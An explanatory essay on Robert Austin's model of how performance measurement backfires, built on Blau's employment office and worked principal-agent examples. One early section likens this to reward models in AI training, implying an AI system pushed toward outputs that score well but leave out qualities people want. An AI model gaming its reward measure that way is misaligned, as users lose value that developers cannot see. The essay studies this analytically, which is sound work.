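# Austin's model of when performance measurement backfires, and what it implies for reward models

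## Background: jobs with several parts, and an office that counted interviews

Austin's model of performance measurement explains why an organization can become worse off after it starts rewarding people for measured results. Robert Austin (1996) developed it in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* for jobs with several parts, only some of which a manager can count well. People who gain from a higher count put more effort into the parts that are counted, and they may neglect others that are essential to the job. Austin built the model with tools from economics, but his leading example is a sociological study from the 1950s. Developers who train AI systems on automatic scores face a similar problem, since the scores may cover only some of the qualities that people want.

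### Blau's employment office

Peter Blau, whom the National Academy of Sciences (2024) counts among the founders of organizational sociology, wrote his dissertation and first book on bureaucracy. The book, *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), contains case studies of two government agencies. One was a state employment agency in the United States. Its staff interviewed job seekers and referred them to employers with vacancies. Someone also had to find those vacancies.

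At first, supervisors rated the interviewers by how many interviews they held. Austin and Pat Larkey, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had influenced his thinking, use the office as their main case in *The Future of Performance Measurement* (2002), a Cambridge University Press chapter on measuring knowledge work. They report that interviewers shifted most of their effort into interviewing and away from locating new job openings, and that the office placed fewer people in work. They give no figure for the lost placements. An interview with an applicant for whom the office had no vacancy added as much to the count as one that led to a job. The count also favored haste, as Rothstein (2008) points out in *Holding Accountability to Account*, a review of incentive schemes for American education policy makers.

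The managers saw that something was wrong and added seven indicators to the count of interviews. These included the number of referrals, the number of placements, and ratios such as the percentage of interviews that resulted in a referral. The change was sensible because an interviewer who only conducted interviews would now have poor ratios, and the indicators now included placements, which were the office's purpose.

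For a while the eight measures seemed to work. Then it emerged that staff had adapted again. Some of them destroyed, at the end of the day, the slips for interviews that had produced no referral. Suppose an interviewer saw twenty people and referred ten of them, a rate of 50 percent. If she threw away five of the ten unsuccessful slips, her record showed ten referrals from fifteen interviews, or 67 percent, and nobody was any closer to a job. Other staff made use of temporary layoffs. When a factory sent workers home for a short time and was certain to recall them, interviewers pretended to refer those workers to their own old jobs. That improved the placement statistics and, as Rothstein notes, wasted everybody's time. (Austin and Larkey credit the discovery of the destroyed slips to a replication of Blau's study, although the page they cite for it is in Blau's own book.)

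Accounts differ on whether the agency fixed the problem. According to Austin and Larkey, further attempts to fix the system by adding many more measures failed because employees adapted every time. Rothstein reports that Blau thought the problem was solved, though some gaming remained, once the agency combined several indicators with supervisors' judgment. Supervisors could base no more than 40 percent of an employee's evaluation on the statistics.

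Blau's later summary is closer to Rothstein's version. In *Formal Organization*, Blau (1957) wrote that quantitative evaluation in one agency had raised productivity, improved relations between interviewers and their supervisors, and made staff more impartial toward clients. He also found that it made employees compete in ways that interfered with the work. Supervisors who relied on the records had less need to check up on staff, and employees started a larger share of the conversations between them. The single count of interviews did damage, and the broader set of measures probably did better, though staff kept gaming it. The stronger claim that adding measures never helped is hard to reconcile with Blau's summary.

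Soviet industry is better evidence for that stronger claim. When planners set the target for sheet glass in tonnes, they got overly heavy glass, and a target in square meters would have made it too thin. They tried adding indicators, but then had to decide how much each should count, which they could not do from a distance. Rothstein reports that enterprises eventually faced as many as 500 indicators, more than any local manager could handle.

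### Principal, agent and customer

Economists describe situations like this with two roles. The *principal* hires an *agent* to do the work and sets the agent's rewards. Austin adds a *customer*, who judges what the work is worth. In the employment office, the managers were the principal and the interviewers were the agents. The customers, on the most natural reading, were the job seekers and employers the office served.

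*Effort* is the time and attention that the agent puts into the job. It is limited, so the agent must divide it among the activities that make up the work. This division is the agent's *effort allocation*. A *reward* is anything the agent values that the principal can make conditional on performance. Austin includes a better chance of promotion as well as bonuses and merit pay.

Austin and Larkey call a dimension of work *critical* if the job produces no value unless the agent puts some effort into that dimension. Finding vacancies was critical to the employment office's work, because even careful interviews with applicants achieve nothing if nobody contacts employers. The managers had measured interviewing, which was also necessary, but not the search for vacancies.

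*Dysfunction* here means that measured performance rises while value to the customer falls below what it would have been without the reward scheme. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, who wrote the management book *Peopleware*, describe the same pattern in their foreword to Austin's book: a manager tracks some parameter hoping to improve a goal, and the parameter rises while the goal gets worse. Because the comparison is with having no scheme, a system can be gamed without being dysfunctional. If interviewers waste an hour a week on fake referrals, but the system still gets more people into jobs than the office would manage without it, there is no dysfunction. By this test, the office that counted only interviews is a fairly clear case of dysfunction, but the office with eight measures may not be.

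The same roles appear in the training of AI systems. Developers train a *reward model* to score another AI system's outputs. Typically, they ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same request, then adjust the reward model until it scores the preferred answer higher. The AI system then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developers correspond to the principal, the system to the agent, and the users to the customers. The parallel is loose because an interviewer wants a good rating and works out how to get one, whereas training pushes an AI system's behavior toward whatever scores well, whether or not the system wants anything.

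### The case for paying by results

Economists have a serious argument for rewarding a count, despite the harm this can do. The argument's basic form is a model that Stephen Ross introduced in 1973 and Bengt Holmstrom refined in 1979. Austin and Larkey call it the Ross-Holmstrom model and treat nearly all later economic models of the problem as variations on it.

The model has one principal, one agent and one task. The principal wants to maximize the difference between the value of the agent's output and the agent's pay. The agent wants income, and dislikes effort and risk. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works, either because watching all day would defeat the purpose of hiring someone, or because the agent is a specialist whose work the principal doesn't fully understand. Instead, the principal sees a signal, such as monthly sales, that depends partly on effort and partly on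 luck. More effort makes bad signals less likely. The principal must find the pay schedule that leaves them best off while still giving the agent enough to take the job.

A simplified version shows how the answer comes out. Let the agent choose an amount of effort *e*, which is worth *e* to the principal and costs the agent *e*²/2. The signal is *e* plus random noise that averages zero and has variance *v*. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a share *b* of the signal. The agent will then choose *e* = *b*, since up to that point each extra bit of effort earns more than it costs. But pay now also varies with luck, and a cautious agent has to receive compensation for that. The compensation comes to *rb*²*v*/2, where *r* stands for how strongly the agent dislikes risk. What remains for the two of them to divide is

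*b* − *b*²/2 − *rb*²*v*/2,

and this is largest when *b* = 1/(1 + *rv*).

With *r* and *v* both equal to 1, the best share is one half, and the principal and the agent have a gain of 0.25 to divide. A flat wage (*b* = 0) brings no effort and no gain. If the principal could observe effort and pay for it directly, the gain would be 0.5. The agent's exposure to luck therefore halves the possible gain, but some reward for results is still better than none. More noise makes the best share smaller, but never zero.

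In the general model, too, measuring and rewarding performance costs the principal more than paying for observed effort would, and risk reduces the two sides' combined gain. The best pay schedule again includes a part that rises with the signal, a result economists often cite both to explain and to justify sales commissions.

Later in this tradition, Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar (1989) distinguished two qualities of a good signal. Its *precision* is how far its movements come from effort rather than chance, and its *sensitivity* is how much it moves when effort changes. Both matter to a sales manager whose figures depend on the weather, but checking for them would not have helped Blau's managers much. A count of interviews is probably quite precise as a record of interviewing, and it certainly rises when people interview more. In the formula above, low noise means a large *b*, so a manager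 who applied the single-task model to the interview count would have tied rewards to it strongly.

Economists using the model assume, sometimes without stating it, that more effort makes more valuable output more likely. This is almost certainly true when a job has a single task. It can fail when a job has several parts, because an agent can work harder but produce less of value by putting the extra effort into the wrong parts. The variable *e* doesn't capture this because it measures only the total amount of effort, not how the agent divides it.

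### Ridgway's warning and Austin's three questions

Well before Ross's paper, management researchers had collected cases that suggest the opposite. V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* appeared in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1956. According to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, Ridgway sorted measurement schemes by how many numbers they used and found problems with every kind.

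When managers relied on a single measure, people improved it at the expense of the rest of their job. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and toward the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases while more urgent ones waited. Production managers trying to set monthly records neglected repairs and maintenance. Using several measures avoids this problem, but each person then has to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A composite score settles that question in advance by adding the measures together with fixed weights. In Ridgway's example, from the US Air Force, a composite score brought tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews.

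Austin and Larkey quote Ridgway's conclusion that quantitative measures of all three kinds "have undesirable consequences for overall organizational performance." Taken alone, the quotation makes him sound more hostile to measurement than he was. He opened the paper by calling such measurements useful tools, objected to their indiscriminate use, and ended by asking for more research. His evidence is also not independent of Blau's. His examples include public employment interviewers whose superiors judged them by the number of interviews, and these interviewers and the investigators match the two agencies in Blau's book. The paper is better read as a collection of suggestive cases than as a second confirmation.

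Ridgway also saw that a manager's intentions may not matter much. Austin separates *motivational measurement*, which is meant to change the behavior of the people measured, from *informational measurement*, which is meant only to help managers learn about the work. Ridgway had observed that staff tend to treat even informational figures as a sign of which parts of the job are important. They have good reason to, because a manager who promises to use a number only for planning may use it to decide promotions the next year.

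This left two bodies of research in conflict. Economists had derived that the best available arrangement was pay that rises with measured output, while sociologists and management scholars kept finding such arrangements where damage had occurred. Austin and Larkey trace the conflict to completeness. The Ross-Holmstrom model assumes that the measure captures everything that matters, and the measure in Blau's office did not. Economists also came to see this gap, and in 1991 Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom published a model with several tasks. Outside economics, Austin found some experts who treated measurement as almost a miracle cure and others who thought it inescapably harmful, and the two groups seemed largely to ignore each other.

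Austin, born in 1962, studied at Swarthmore College and then at Carnegie Mellon, where he wrote the doctoral thesis that grew into *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*. The publisher's description of the book calls the thesis award-winning. It reached DeMarco and Lister unannounced, in a pile of mail. Austin had interviewed DeMarco for the project a year earlier, but DeMarco had forgotten. The two men read the thesis, sent copies to colleagues and to influential people in the measurement field, and pressed Austin to turn it into a book.

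Austin organized the book around three questions:

1. How should organizations use measurement to become more efficient and effective?
2. Why do real organizations so often use it badly, so that measurement programs fail or do harm?
3. What follows in practice from the answers?

The second question concerns managers as well as staff, because the people who run a harmful scheme often do not notice the harm. Austin drew on writing from economics, management, statistics and theater, and he interviewed eight specialists in measuring software development. Some of them disagreed with him, and he thought some of their advice could cause measurement to fail. But his main answers come from his own model, which resembles the economists' models. It let him vary one feature of a measurement scheme at a time to see when the scheme succeeds and when it must fail.

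## The parts of Austin's model

Austin's model starts from a job with only two activities. In *Chapter Nine. A Summary of the Model*, Austin uses the example of Blau's employment office, where the activities are interviewing applicants and referring them to employers. He accepts that the real job was more complicated but uses two activities to make the explanation easier. Referring applicants depends on finding vacancies, so the search for vacancies can stand for the second activity.

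Holmstrom and Milgrom had already modeled a job with several tasks, but Austin argues in *Chapter Five. Constructing a Model of Measurement and Dysfunction* that going further requires a new model. A model in his sense is a few simple assumptions and the conclusions that follow from them, so this section goes through the assumptions one at a time.

The accounting researchers Günther and Grüning restated Austin's model in equations in *On the Selection of Measures to Quantify Organisational Performance* (2002), and the formulas below are theirs. They wanted to add the costs and errors of measurement, and they also changed some of Austin's assumptions.

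### The customer and the best mix

The single-task model had no need for a customer, because there was nothing to judge except how much effort the agent gave. With two activities, someone has to say which division of the hours is better. In Günther and Grüning's version, the customer also supplies the money by buying the product at a price that depends on how satisfied they are. The principal therefore cares about the customer's opinion for the sake of revenue. (A public employment office charges no such price. Its equivalent of revenue would be something like success in getting people into jobs.)

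A diagram can show what the customer wants, with hours of interviewing on the horizontal axis and hours of searching for vacancies on the vertical axis. Each point is one possible effort allocation. Austin calls a line that joins all the points the customer values equally a *same-value line*, and economists call it an indifference curve. It works like a contour line on a map, with higher values farther from the corner where the axes meet.

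Günther and Grüning calculate value by multiplying the two efforts, so *x* hours of interviewing and *y* hours of search are worth *xy*. The numbers have no natural unit and serve only for comparison. Four hours of each activity are worth 16, and so are eight hours of either activity with two of the other. The same-value line through these three points is a curve that bulges toward the corner where the axes meet. It never touches either axis, because either activity is worth nothing without the other.

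The points that take eight hours in total form a straight line from eight on one axis to eight on the other. An interviewer who spends one hour interviewing and seven searching produces a value of 7. Two hours and six give 12, three and five give 15, and four and four give 16. After that the value falls in the same steps. The straight line just touches the same-value line for 16 at the point where both activities get four hours, and it reaches no higher same-value line. That point is the *best mix* for eight hours. The best mix for six hours is three and three, and for ten hours it is five and five. Joining these points for every possible total gives the *best-mix path*, which in this example is a straight line rising from the corner at 45 degrees.

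Other customers would have other paths. A blog post, Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, gives the example of a customer who wants 40 percent cooking and 60 percent cleaning, whose path is also straight. But the definition doesn't require the proportions to stay the same. An office that could spare only two hours a day might do best to spend nearly all of them on finding vacancies, then divide its time more evenly as the total grew, so its best-mix path would be a curve.

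### What the agent wants

Austin's agent has three motives. As in the older models, the agent wants money and dislikes work. The third motive is *internal motivation*, the agent's own wish to produce what the customer values.

The agent's dislike of work depends only on total effort. In Austin's example, the agent dislikes spending five units of effort on one activity and three on the other, written (5, 3), as much as spending all eight on the first, written (8, 0). This is a strong assumption. An interviewer who enjoyed meeting applicants and hated telephoning employers would drift toward interviewing even if nobody measured either activity.

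But the agent doesn't dislike all work. Günther and Grüning assume that a person on a fixed wage will do a basic amount to avoid boredom, and they write the discomfort of working as (*x* + *y* − *d*)², where *d* is the total that causes no discomfort. If *d* is four hours, the fifth hour of work adds 1 to the discomfort and the tenth adds 11, so each extra hour is harder to obtain than the one before.

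Internal motivation enters as a share *a* of the customer's value, somewhere between zero and one. Altogether, the agent tries to maximize

pay + *axy* − (*x* + *y* − *d*)².

When *a* is one half, the agent's own satisfaction from pleasing the customer is 7.5 at (5, 3) and zero at (8, 0). The two allocations are equally tiring, so an agent paid the same for both will now choose (5, 3) over (8, 0). The agent would slightly prefer (4, 4), which gives a satisfaction of 8. Internal motivation makes the agent rank equally tiring allocations in the same order as the customer. When *a* is zero, the agent doesn't care which of them to choose, and this is how Günther and Grüning represent the agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

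Here their version differs from Austin's. They read Austin's agent as thinking of the customer only when giving more than the basic effort, and they found this inconsistent. Their agent thinks of the customer throughout, so an agent who would work four hours just to avoid boredom works about 4.6 hours when *a* is one half. The two versions may differ less than this suggests, because Austin places the effort of an unsupervised agent on the best-mix path, so the customer's wishes must at least guide how his agent divides the basic effort.

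Economists don't usually assume this kind of motivation, though behavioral researchers find it unremarkable. It matters a great deal to Austin's later conclusions. In *Performance-based incentives in knowledge work*, Austin and Larkey (2000) concluded that tying pay to measured performance is effective in such work only if the workers are intrinsically motivated.

### What the principal knows and can observe

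As in the single-task model, the principal wants profit. In *Chapter Eight. Designing Incentive Systems*, Austin assumes that the principal and the agent both know the customer's same-value lines and best-mix path. Any harm in the model therefore comes from incentives, not from misunderstanding what the customer wants.

This assumption credits both sides with knowledge they may lack. The Soviet planners did not know how to weigh their indicators, so they would have set poor targets even with perfect measurements. Code Arcana calls the agent's knowledge of the customer a critical assumption, because most organizations try to keep such knowledge within a product management department. An engineer who never hears from customers may work on the wrong things even while trying to please them.

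The principal cannot see the agent's effort without measuring it, and some activities are much cheaper to measure than others. An employment office can count its interview slips at almost no cost, but a supervisor might have to listen to telephone calls or question employers to find out how thoroughly someone looked for vacancies. According to Günther and Grüning, Austin treats an activity as unobservable when measuring it costs a great deal, but does not build that cost into the model. They give each activity its own one-time measurement cost, which is infinite if nobody could measure the activity.

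In the basic version of Günther and Grüning's model, any measurement the principal pays for is exact. They add random error in an extension. Luck was the main difficulty in the single-task model, so leaving it out at first is useful because any remaining problem must come from what the principal measures.

The model also assumes that the principal sees the agent's true effort on any measured activity, which rules out the rushed interviews and destroyed slips in the office Blau studied. The agent can neglect the unmeasured activity but cannot falsify the measured one, so a scheme that looks safe in the model may still be open to cheating in practice.

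Günther and Grüning also don't consider a contract that pays the agent directly for the value produced, which a principal who knows the customer's tastes and receives the revenue could work out. In real organizations such a contract often wouldn't work because, as Austin and Larkey explain in *The future of performance measurement*, it is rarely easy to say who contributed what to the final product when people work together. That problem can't arise in a model with a single agent, so the absence of pay for final value is best understood as an assumption about jobs of this kind.

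### Pay for reaching a target

In the single-task model, the agent received a share of the signal's value. Günther and Grüning instead use an all-or-nothing contract. The principal sets a target for measured effort and pays the salary only if the agent reaches it. The agent complies because it would otherwise have no income.

Austin lets the principal set the target as a particular allocation, such as five hours of interviewing and three of search, or (5, 3), rather than as a total of eight hours. An agent could meet a total of eight hours by interviewing all day, which would be worth nothing to the customer. The (5, 3) target rules that out, but the principal can enforce it only by measuring both activities. If the principal measures only interviewing, the target can cover only interviewing, and the agent decides how much to search.

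The contract simplifies the analysis because the principal only has to choose a point on the diagram. With exact measurement, an agent who does the required work is certain to be paid, so the principal doesn't have to compensate anyone for bad luck. Real pay schemes are often more gradual, although a bonus for reaching a sales quota is close to this contract. Günther and Grüning acknowledge the general criticism that principal-agent theory produces contracts nobody observes in practice. They reply that they are more interested in which measures to choose than in the form of the contract.

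Their version differs most from Austin's in how it treats the amount of pay. They fix the principal's budget for pay in advance and say that this is consistent with Austin, but that is hard to reconcile with his text. Austin writes that the amount the agent must receive rises with total effort, and his principal weighs that rising cost against the extra revenue from each allocation.

With a fixed budget, the principal pays nothing more for extra effort. So if measurement is cheap enough, the principal in Günther and Grüning's model demands as much effort as the agent can give, which in their numerical example is five hours of each activity. In that example *d* is four and *a* is one half, so the agent has a discomfort of 36 and a satisfaction of 12.5 from pleasing the customer. The agent therefore takes a net loss if the pay is worth less than 23.5. Günther and Grüning admit that their model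 allows such cases, and say that Austin's does too.

They argue that including the cost of extra effort would change how hard the agent works, but not which activities the principal should measure. This seems right for the best mix of activities, because the agent's discomfort depends only on total effort. It is less convincing for deciding whether to have a reward scheme at all. A scheme that produces a small gain for the customer looks profitable if pay is fixed, but the gain may not cover the extra pay that Austin's agent would need.

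### Critical dimensions

To test whether a dimension is *critical*, set the effort on it to zero and ask whether the work still has any value.

Both activities in the employment office are critical. An interviewer can make up for searching a little less by interviewing more, but cannot make up for not searching at all.

By contrast, a salesperson might sell equally well by telephoning customers or visiting them. The value of the work is then *x* + *y*, and neither activity is critical. The same-value lines are straight and run from one axis to the other, just like the lines of equal total effort, so every mix of calls and visits is a best mix.

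Many jobs fall between these extremes. Suppose a mechanic spends *x* hours on repairs and *y* hours on tool care, and the value of the work is *x*(1 + *y*). Tool care makes each hour of repair more productive, but some repairs get done without it, so only repairs are critical.

| Hours on the first and second activity | Interviewing and search: *xy* | Calls and visits: *x* + *y* | Repairs and tool care: *x*(1 + *y*) |
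|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 and 3 | 15 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 and 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 and 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

(The values are comparable within a column but not between columns.)

A mechanic who completely neglects the tools loses more than half of the possible value, even though tool care is not critical. The definition also doesn't specify how much effort a critical activity needs. An interviewer who spends six minutes of an eight-hour day searching for vacancies and the rest interviewing has put some effort into both, but the result is worth only 0.79.

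Austin and Larkey call a measurement system incomplete when it fails to capture all the critical dimensions of the work. Rewards can do harm even when a system is complete in this sense, because a job may have no critical dimensions. Suppose a salesperson spends *x* hours on calls and *y* hours on visits, and an hour of visits sells twice as much as an hour of calls. The value of the work is *x* + 2*y*, so neither activity is indispensable, and six hours of visits are worth 12. If the manager then rewards only calls, the salesperson may switch to eight hours of calls, which are worth 8, and so work longer but sell less.

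The list of critical dimensions can also change. Austin and Larkey think this happens often in knowledge work, which may benefit from effort on things nobody anticipated. A set of measures that was complete when a project began may be incomplete a few months later.

### Distortion and dysfunction

A reward scheme can change both how much effort the agent gives and how the agent divides it. *Distortion* occurs when the scheme shifts the agent's effort away from the best mix. The customer can still become better off, because the agent may be working more.

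Suppose an interviewer with no reward scheme spends three hours on interviewing and three on search, which is worth 9 to the customer. Her manager then starts rewarding interviewing. If she responds with six hours of interviewing and two of search, the value rises to 12. The best mix for eight hours would have given 16, so the scheme has distorted her effort, but the customer has still gained. If she instead spends eight hours on interviewing and one on search, the value falls to 8. This second response is *dysfunction* as well as distortion, because the customer is worse off than before the scheme, even though she works three hours longer and her measured performance has more than doubled.

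On the diagram, the same-value line through her starting point separates the two outcomes. The point for six hours of interviewing and one and a half hours of search lies exactly on that line. If she interviewed for six hours and searched for any less than one and a half, the customer would be worse off than with no scheme.

In *Chapter Two. A Closer Look at Measurement Dysfunction*, Austin defines dysfunction as the consequences of an organization's actions that interfere with the spirit of its stated intentions. He refers to the spirit because managers can satisfy the letter of those intentions and still do harm. At the airline TWA, for example, managers raised profits as the organization said it wanted, but not in the way it had in mind.

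Within the model, this definition leads to much the same judgments as one based on value to the customer, because the principal's revenue depends on the customer's satisfaction. Outside the model, the judgments can differ. For example, a company that intended to sell poor goods quickly, and did so, would have fulfilled both the letter and the spirit of its plan while harming its customers.

Austin also uses "dysfunction" for damage to information. He imagines official grades for fruit and vegetables, meant to let buyers and sellers trade by telephone without inspecting the goods. Some grades fetch higher prices, so farmers start working toward the grade, and it then describes the produce less reliably. Austin counts this as dysfunction, whether or not shoppers are worse off than they would be without grades, because the grades no longer do what their designers intended.

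DeMarco and Lister's definition is stricter because it requires the goal itself to get worse. But they also write that anything a manager measures is likely to show at least some dysfunction. That claim is much easier to believe if "dysfunction" means some distortion than if it means that the goal gets worse.

Code Arcana adopts this looser reading and calls a system dysfunctional whenever the agent departs from the customer's preferred ratio. The interviewer who moved to six hours and two therefore counts as dysfunctional, even though the customer gained. The review also concludes that incentives are necessarily dysfunctional if they leave out any important dimension. Under the looser reading, this is close to true by definition, since rewarding one part of a job will usually pull some effort toward it. It doesn't show whether the organization would be better off without the incentives.

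The strict sense is more useful for that decision. But it compares results under a scheme with what they would have been without one, so figures from before and after the scheme began can mislead. If factories stop hiring during a recession, an employment office may hold more interviews and place fewer people than the year before. That is dysfunction only if the office would have placed more people without the scheme. A boom can hide dysfunction, because placements may rise even if they would have risen further had the managers rewarded nothing.

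## No, full and partial supervision compared

The principal in Austin's model can choose among three arrangements. Under *no supervision*, rewards do not depend on measurement. Under *full supervision*, the principal measures and rewards every critical dimension of the work. Under *partial supervision*, the principal measures and rewards only some critical dimensions and lets the agent decide about the rest. "Supervision" refers only to rewards based on measurement, so employees whose manager talks to them all day are still unsupervised if no measurement affects their pay or prospects.

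Austin opens his eleventh chapter by saying that the best investment in measurement may result in no, full or partial supervision, depending on the organization, the task and the employees' internal motivation. Some readers, including Code Arcana, take the book to say that partial supervision is always dysfunctional, which is a stronger claim than Austin makes. A small numerical example shows how each of the three can be best.

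### One interviewer and a ten-hour day

The example is an illustration and not Austin's own. An interviewer in an employment office spends *x* hours a day interviewing applicants and *y* hours searching for vacancies. She cannot work more than ten hours in total. The value of her day to the customer is

*V* = 2√(*xy*).

This formula ranks her possible days in the same order as the simpler *xy*, so the same-value lines and the best-mix path don't move. The square root only changes the scale, so that a day in the best mix is worth as many units as it has hours. For example, three hours of each activity are worth 6, and five hours of each are worth 10.

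Her own payoff, before pay, is

0.6*V* − (*x* + *y*)²/20.

The first term is her internal motivation, which gives her 0.6 units of satisfaction for every unit of value to the customer. The second is her tiredness, which depends only on her total hours. For simplicity, we assume that a unit of value brings the principal a unit of revenue, and that a unit of pay makes up for a unit of lost payoff.

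With no supervision, she earns the same wage whatever she does, so she maximizes this payoff. She splits any total evenly because that produces the most value. A day of *T* hours is then worth *T* to the customer, and her payoff is 0.6*T* − *T*²/20. One more hour adds 0.6 to her satisfaction and about *T*/10 to her tiredness, so she stops at six hours, where the two are equal. She works three hours on each activity, written (3, 3), and produces a value of 6. Her payoff is 3.6 − 1.8 = 1.8.

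In *Software-Related Measurement*, a set of slides explaining Austin's model to software managers, Kaner (2007) describes the same behavior in words. The unsupervised employee works as long as pleasing the customer is worth the effort to her, and she arranges her hours to benefit the customer most. She does good work, but less of it than the principal would like.

With full supervision, the principal can set a target for both activities. The best target is (5, 5), because a day's value cannot exceed the hours worked and the agent has only ten. Value rises to 10 because she works four hours longer, with the same mix as before. Her payoff before pay falls to 6 − 5 = 1, so the principal must pay her at least 0.8 more than before to leave her no worse off. If measurement is free, this is well worth it for the principal, because revenue rises by 4.

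### What happens when only interviews count

Now suppose the principal can measure only interviewing. The interviewer must meet a target of *x* hours to receive her pay, and she chooses *y* for herself. Another hour of search adds about 0.6√(*x*/*y*) to her satisfaction and (*x* + *y*)/10 to her tiredness. Unless she runs out of hours first, she searches until these are equal:

6√(*x*/*y*) = *x* + *y*.

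With a target of six hours, the solution is *y* ≈ 2.79, which makes both sides of the equation about 8.8. The value to the customer is 2√(6 × 2.79), or about 8.2, well above the 6 the customer gets when nobody measures anything.

The same calculation for other targets gives the following results.

| Hours of interviewing required | Hours of search she chooses | Total hours | Value to the customer |
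|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 (same as no supervision) | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 2.97 | 6.97 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 2.89 | 7.89 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 2.79 | 8.79 | 8.2 |
| 7.35 | 2.65 | 10.00 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 6.0 |
| 9.5 | 0.50 | 10.00 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.0 |

Austin calls the line through the agent's responses the *choice path*. In this example, it starts at (3, 3) with the best-mix path, then separates from it because the agent responds to each higher target by interviewing more but not searching more.

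When the interviewing target rises from three hours to four, she cuts her search by only about two minutes. The extra interviewing tires her, which is a reason to search less. But she also has more applicants waiting for jobs, so each vacancy she finds does more good, and she cares about that. Near the starting point, these two effects almost cancel out. Even at a target of six hours, she has cut her search by only about twelve minutes.

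This changes when the target reaches about 7.35 hours, because her ten-hour day is then full. At that point 6√(*x*/*y*) = 10, so interviewing takes 25/9 times as long as search. Any further hour of interviewing must come out of search, however much she cares about the customer. An hour of search is then worth about 1.67 to the customer, against 0.6 for an hour of interviewing, so value starts to fall. It falls faster as search gets scarcer, and at a target of nine hours it is back to 6, which she used to produce in six hours of work instead of ten.

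Beyond nine hours the scheme is dysfunctional. She interviews the most, but the customer is worse off than with no scheme. Nehrlich's (2007) blog review of the book, *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations, by Robert D. Austin*, retells a case resembling this extreme. Amazon measured its customer service representatives by the calls they answered per hour. One of them, Mike Daisey, hung up on every third caller and won an award for customer service. The anecdote covers only one representative, but it shows how little of the unmeasured part of a job may remain when someone puts all their effort into the measured part.

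Each number in the table combines two effects, because a target raises total effort but also moves it away from the best mix. At a target of six hours, she works 2.8 hours more than before, which would have added 2.8 to the value in the best mix. Distortion takes away 0.6, leaving a gain of about 2.2. At nine hours, the extra effort could have added 4, but distortion takes away all 4. Distortion is present at every target above three hours, but it outweighs the extra effort only above nine.

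Partial supervision can be better than none, so "measure everything or nothing" is not a general result. Full supervision gives 10 and no supervision gives 6, while a moderate target for interviewing alone gives more than 8. In this example, full supervision is better than partial if measurement costs nothing. Whether partial supervision is better than none depends on how high the principal sets the target.

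The harm also depends on the ten-hour limit. If she could work without limit and her motivation stayed at 0.6, value would keep rising with the target and approach 12. Her hours would become absurd, however, since a target of 20 hours of interviewing would lead her to work about 21.5 hours in total. For an agent this motivated, partial supervision therefore does harm only when the target uses up time that the unmeasured activity needs. A manager who wants to know whether a target is too high could start by asking how much spare time the staff have left.

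### When measuring weakens internal motivation

So far in the example, the interviewer has cared about the customer as much with a target as without one. Austin did not think a principal could rely on this, and he discussed how external rewards may debase internal motivation.

Suppose a target for interviewing lowers her motivation from 0.6 to 0.2. Her condition for choosing search becomes 2√(*x*/*y*) = *x* + *y*. With a target of six hours, she now searches for only about 0.56 hours, or 34 minutes, and value falls from 6 to about 3.7. When her motivation stayed at 0.6, the same target raised value from 6 to 8.2.

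Changing the interviewing target does not make the scheme worthwhile. With the agent's motivation at 0.2, the highest value any target can achieve is about 3.85, at 9.6 hours of interviewing and 0.4 of search. If her motivation under the scheme is *a*, the highest value from a target on interviewing alone is 20*a*/(1 + *a*²). This is about 8.8 when *a* is 0.6 and 6 when *a* is one third. The principal can therefore gain from partial supervision only if the agent's motivation stays above one third, a little over half its original strength.

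A different interviewer, whose motivation was 0.2 from the start, would respond to the six-hour target in the same way and also produce 3.7. But with no supervision she would work only one hour on each activity, for a value of 2, so the target improves her office's results. The two offices look the same with their targets in place. To tell which had gained and which had lost, an observer would have to know how each interviewer behaved, or would have behaved, without the target.

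An agent with no internal motivation produces value only under full supervision. An interviewer who cares nothing for the customer and finds every hour tiring does no work if nobody measures her. If the principal measures only interviewing, she interviews for as long as the target requires and never looks for a vacancy, so the value is still zero. Kaner calls this a "2-party model", with an employer and an employee but no customer for the employee to care about. He argues that partial supervision cannot be dysfunctional there, because the employee was never going to do the unmeasured work anyway. He adds that more work always yields more results in such a model. That is true for some jobs, but not if the unmeasured activity is critical. The principal in this example would pay for hours of interviewing that achieve nothing.

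A loss of motivation can make full supervision worse for the principal than no supervision, even if the measurements are free and perfect. The target (5, 5) produces 10 whatever the interviewer feels, and Günther and Grüning conclude from their own model that the agent's motivation is irrelevant under full supervision. But they also fix the principal's budget for pay. If pay has to keep the interviewer as well off as before, her motivation matters again. With motivation at 0.2, her payoff from a (5, 5) day is 2 − 5 = −3, which is 4.8 lower than the 1.8 she had when unsupervised. The principal gains 4 in revenue but has to pay her 4.8 more, and so ends up 0.8 worse off than without supervision.

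### A smaller gain in Günther and Grüning's version

Günther and Grüning read Austin as allowing gains from partial supervision, and they see this as his main disagreement with Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). On their reading, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend rewarding no dimension of performance if even one is unobservable, which would rule out measured rewards in almost any real organization. The 1991 paper is less sweeping, since it derives a flat wage for an agent who treats an hour on one task as interchangeable with an hour on another but allows a positive reward in some other cases. Austin's agent also cares about the customer, so under certain conditions a target for one activity increases total effort because the agent does not cut the other activity by the same amount. The principal may then gain.

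A rise in total effort isn't enough to make the customer better off. For example, if value depends on the product of search and interviewing effort, the customer gains only if interviewing grows by a larger factor than search shrinks. Doubling the interviewing helps as long as search falls by less than half.

Günther and Grüning's own numbers leave little room for such a gain. With the work worth *xy* and internal motivation at one half, their agent responds to a target of *x* hours on the measured activity by choosing

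*y* = 4 − 0.75*x*.

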